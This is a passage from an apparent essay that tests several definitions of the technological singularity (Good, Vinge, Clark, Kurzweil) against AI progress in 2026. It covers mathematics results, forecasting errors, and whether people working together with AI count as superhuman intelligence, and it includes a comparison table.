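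The neuroscientist Anil Seth warns against relying on the feeling of being at a turning point. An exponential curve looks impossibly steep ahead and flat behind from every point on it, so people in any decade of steady exponential growth could have that feeling. He is right that the feeling is unreliable, but a falling doubling time is better evidence of a turning point, because the doubling time stays constant in exponential growth.

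For science beyond AI, the evidence is strongest in mathematics. In October OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model on more than 370 open problems, and Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or years to work through them. That comes close to Clark's criterion, at least in one field. Medicine is different. Clark warns that a flood of new drugs would be of little use if only a handful could ever be tested. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar distinction between narrow capabilities, such as optimizing AI software, and the broad ones that most economic effects depend on. The narrow ones could improve rapidly with little effect on the economy.

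Vinge's singularity also makes old models of the future useless. Clark called his lecture *Inside the Event Horizon*, yet he discussed a scenario in which American output reaches 44 trillion dollars by 2030. That would require extraordinary growth of 9 to 10 percent a year, but an economist can still model it. Forecasters did make mistakes, and Cotra's prediction for time horizons at the end of 2026 was already in doubt by February. But assuming faster growth in time horizons would have corrected her forecast, so her mistake doesn't show that forecasting had become impossible.

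### Counting people with their AI

Counting AI tools as part of human ability can make the singularity seem further away or closer, depending on which side of the comparison has the tools. If the people a machine has to beat are allowed to use AI, the singularity seems further away. Raju's colleagues do much worse than Astra without help, but they would probably do about as well if they could see its answers.

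Vinge's definition instead counts the tools as part of the superhuman intelligence, because people who are closely linked to computers can count as superhuman. A physicist who uses Astra can solve problems that no individual could solve alone. If she and Astra count as one mind, superhuman intelligence of a limited kind existed in 2026. Vinge might have objected that typing questions isn't a close enough link, or that Astra did most of the thinking. Still, Altman and Musk are most likely to be right under his definition.

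| What the singularity requires | Compared with people without AI | If people count together with their AI |
|---|---|---|
| A machine far better than anyone at all intellectual activities (Good, 1965) | Not met, since people still lead at some | Not met, and further away |
| Machines that design better machines without people (Good, 1959) | Not met | Not met, since no human baseline is involved |
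| Greater-than-human intelligence by any route (Vinge) | Met in some fields, not in general | Arguably met, if a person with AI is one mind |
| Progress too fast for people to follow (Clark) | Arguably met in mathematics | Less clearly met, since AI can help people follow it |
| A billionfold growth in combined intelligence (Kurzweil) | Not met | Not met, though the total is growing |

Kurzweil's definition always includes machine intelligence, because he expects people to merge with machines. Even so, Clark's vision of a billion virtual scientists would fall far short of the growth in intelligence Kurzweil requires. They would make the world's scientific workforce about a hundred times as large, but if each were as capable as a person, they would add only about an eighth to the combined intelligence of eight billion people.
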